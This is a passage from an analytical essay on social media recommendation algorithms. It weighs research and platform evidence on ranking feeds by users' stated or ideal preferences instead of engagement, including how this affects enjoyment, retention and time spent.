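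The study that came closest to measuring reflective preferences used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one model to predict a person's "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones, based on that person's reactions to other articles. They then recruited 6,488 new people and recommended one article to each, chosen by one of the two models or at random.

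The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. The "ideal" model was more likely than the "actual" model to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | "Actual" model | "Ideal" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
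| Enjoyed reading it | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Would use the service again | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Participants could choose either the recommended article or a random one from a set of ten. Of the people whose recommendation matched their predicted ideals, 60 percent chose the random article. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. The "ideal" group enjoyed it less but felt better off, and said they would pay about a fifth more for the service.

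The pattern is about as clear as reformers could have hoped for, but some of it comes from the questions. Almost anyone will agree that finance tips leave them better off than a paternity scandal, and people who feel guilty about gossip will say that it wasted their time. Readers also lost some enjoyment, and those who count pleasure as part of being better off may think this loss outweighs the benefits. The questions explain less of the answer about using the service again, because it concerns the service as a whole. But the difference was less than 0.2 points, and people were stating an intention after a single article. Those who intend to come back for finance tips may not do so, just as some Quickflix customers ordered documentaries and left them in the envelope.

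### What platforms have found

Only a platform can check such intentions against months of behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises what companies had learned, based on a workshop with 18 experts and public evidence. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted answers to surveys about individual items. The experts agreed that such surveys can increase retention, which is how often people choose to come back.

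In these surveys, users generally say whether a post was worth their time or whether they want more like it, so their answers are stated preferences with little reflection behind them. Predictions of those answers can also be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. A feed that relied on them alone would often fail to show users what they had asked for.

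Some of the best public evidence on retention concerns quality ratings by classifiers and paid raters, not users' preferences, but it shows that short tests can mislead. After YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent at three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. They were more active after one month, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but less active after two years.

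Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company that had judged YouTube's change after three weeks might have dropped it. The same could happen to a survey-based feed that people come to value slowly, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

That also makes success stories hard to interpret. Meta says its survey model for Facebook Reels significantly improved its recommendations, and PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that likes, shares and follows went up. This shows that a feed can use survey answers and still keep users engaged. But companies tend to launch and publicise changes that help their business, so the published cases will make these two goals look more compatible than they are.

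Other researchers at Meta have designed a survey question to predict retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ask people straight after a recommendation whether they intend to return for similar content. They argue that existing surveys measure only a post's immediate value. Their question covers future use, but it doesn't measure whether people are glad to return. Someone who has given up trying to quit might truthfully answer that they intend to come back.

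Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls relying on what people have chosen through controls and settings the most robust approach where such data exist. For the many people who never use these controls, it suggests looking at the accounts they follow. The finding that, on X, followed accounts matched people's values gives that suggestion some support. Following an account also takes a moment's thought, and the choice lasts. But the ranking influences whom people follow, because they tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

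In 2020, Facebook looked at a different kind of survey answer, on whether people thought posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, were rated bad for the world more often than average and good for the world less often. That is worrying for a company that spreads posts by engagement, but it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook ranked posts by these ratings.

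Whether someone thinks a post is good for the world isn't evidence of whether they want to see it. Someone may think a celebrity feud is bad for the world and still want to read every word of it. A feed ranked by these judgments would follow users' moral opinions about what everyone should see. Those opinions may be well considered, and using them might help with the problem of people screening out their opponents, but the platform couldn't claim to be giving each person what they want.

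### Whether lower use is a failure

Companies worry that people will use a stated-preference feed less. Experiments with chronological feeds, which more Americans say they prefer, suggest the worry is reasonable. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

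Critics of engagement ranking can answer that they would expect time spent to fall if people now stay longer than they want to, as in the model of impulsive and reflective selves. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment also reduced use, and few would call that a failure. If a company rejects every change that reduces time spent, it will also reject any change that reduces overuse.

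But people also leave feeds that have become worse. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, because the usual ranking had been filtering some of them out. Some people may have spent less time there because they had regained control of their evenings, and others because they were tired of junk, but we can't work out how much each contributed from the total drop in time spent.

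It would help to ask people beforehand how long they want to spend. Suppose two people each use an app for an hour a day, and a new feed cuts this to 45 minutes. One had said she wanted to spend 40 minutes, so she is now 15 minutes closer to her goal. The other was content with an hour and is now 15 minutes short of that. The company's records show the same 25 percent fall for both. Like the second person, many of the people Allcott and colleagues studied did not want to change their phone use.

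The number of visits is also useful evidence, because opening an app is usually more of a decision than letting the next clip play. If sessions get shorter but people come back as often as before, they have probably lost mainly minutes they didn't want. If they stop coming back, the feed has a problem, or they have decided they are better off without the app, a possibility Ted Sanders raised about Netflix's subscribers. Asking the people who left would help show which, but platforms have little reason to pay to find out.

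Apart from the problem of measurement, companies funded by advertising have an incentive to keep people on the site for longer, as Milli and colleagues note. They find some grounds for optimism in an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which demoting politically hostile posts on Twitter did not reduce how much people liked and shared. But hostility may be an easier case, because people can read a pleasant post instead of an angry one and stay just as long. If someone asks the app to help her get to bed by eleven, the company can't do that without reducing the time she spends on it.

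What she does instead still matters, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' simulations. The company's figures would look the same whether she went to sleep or opened a rival app that ranks purely by engagement, so a fair test of stated-preference ranking would have to track what people do after they close the app.
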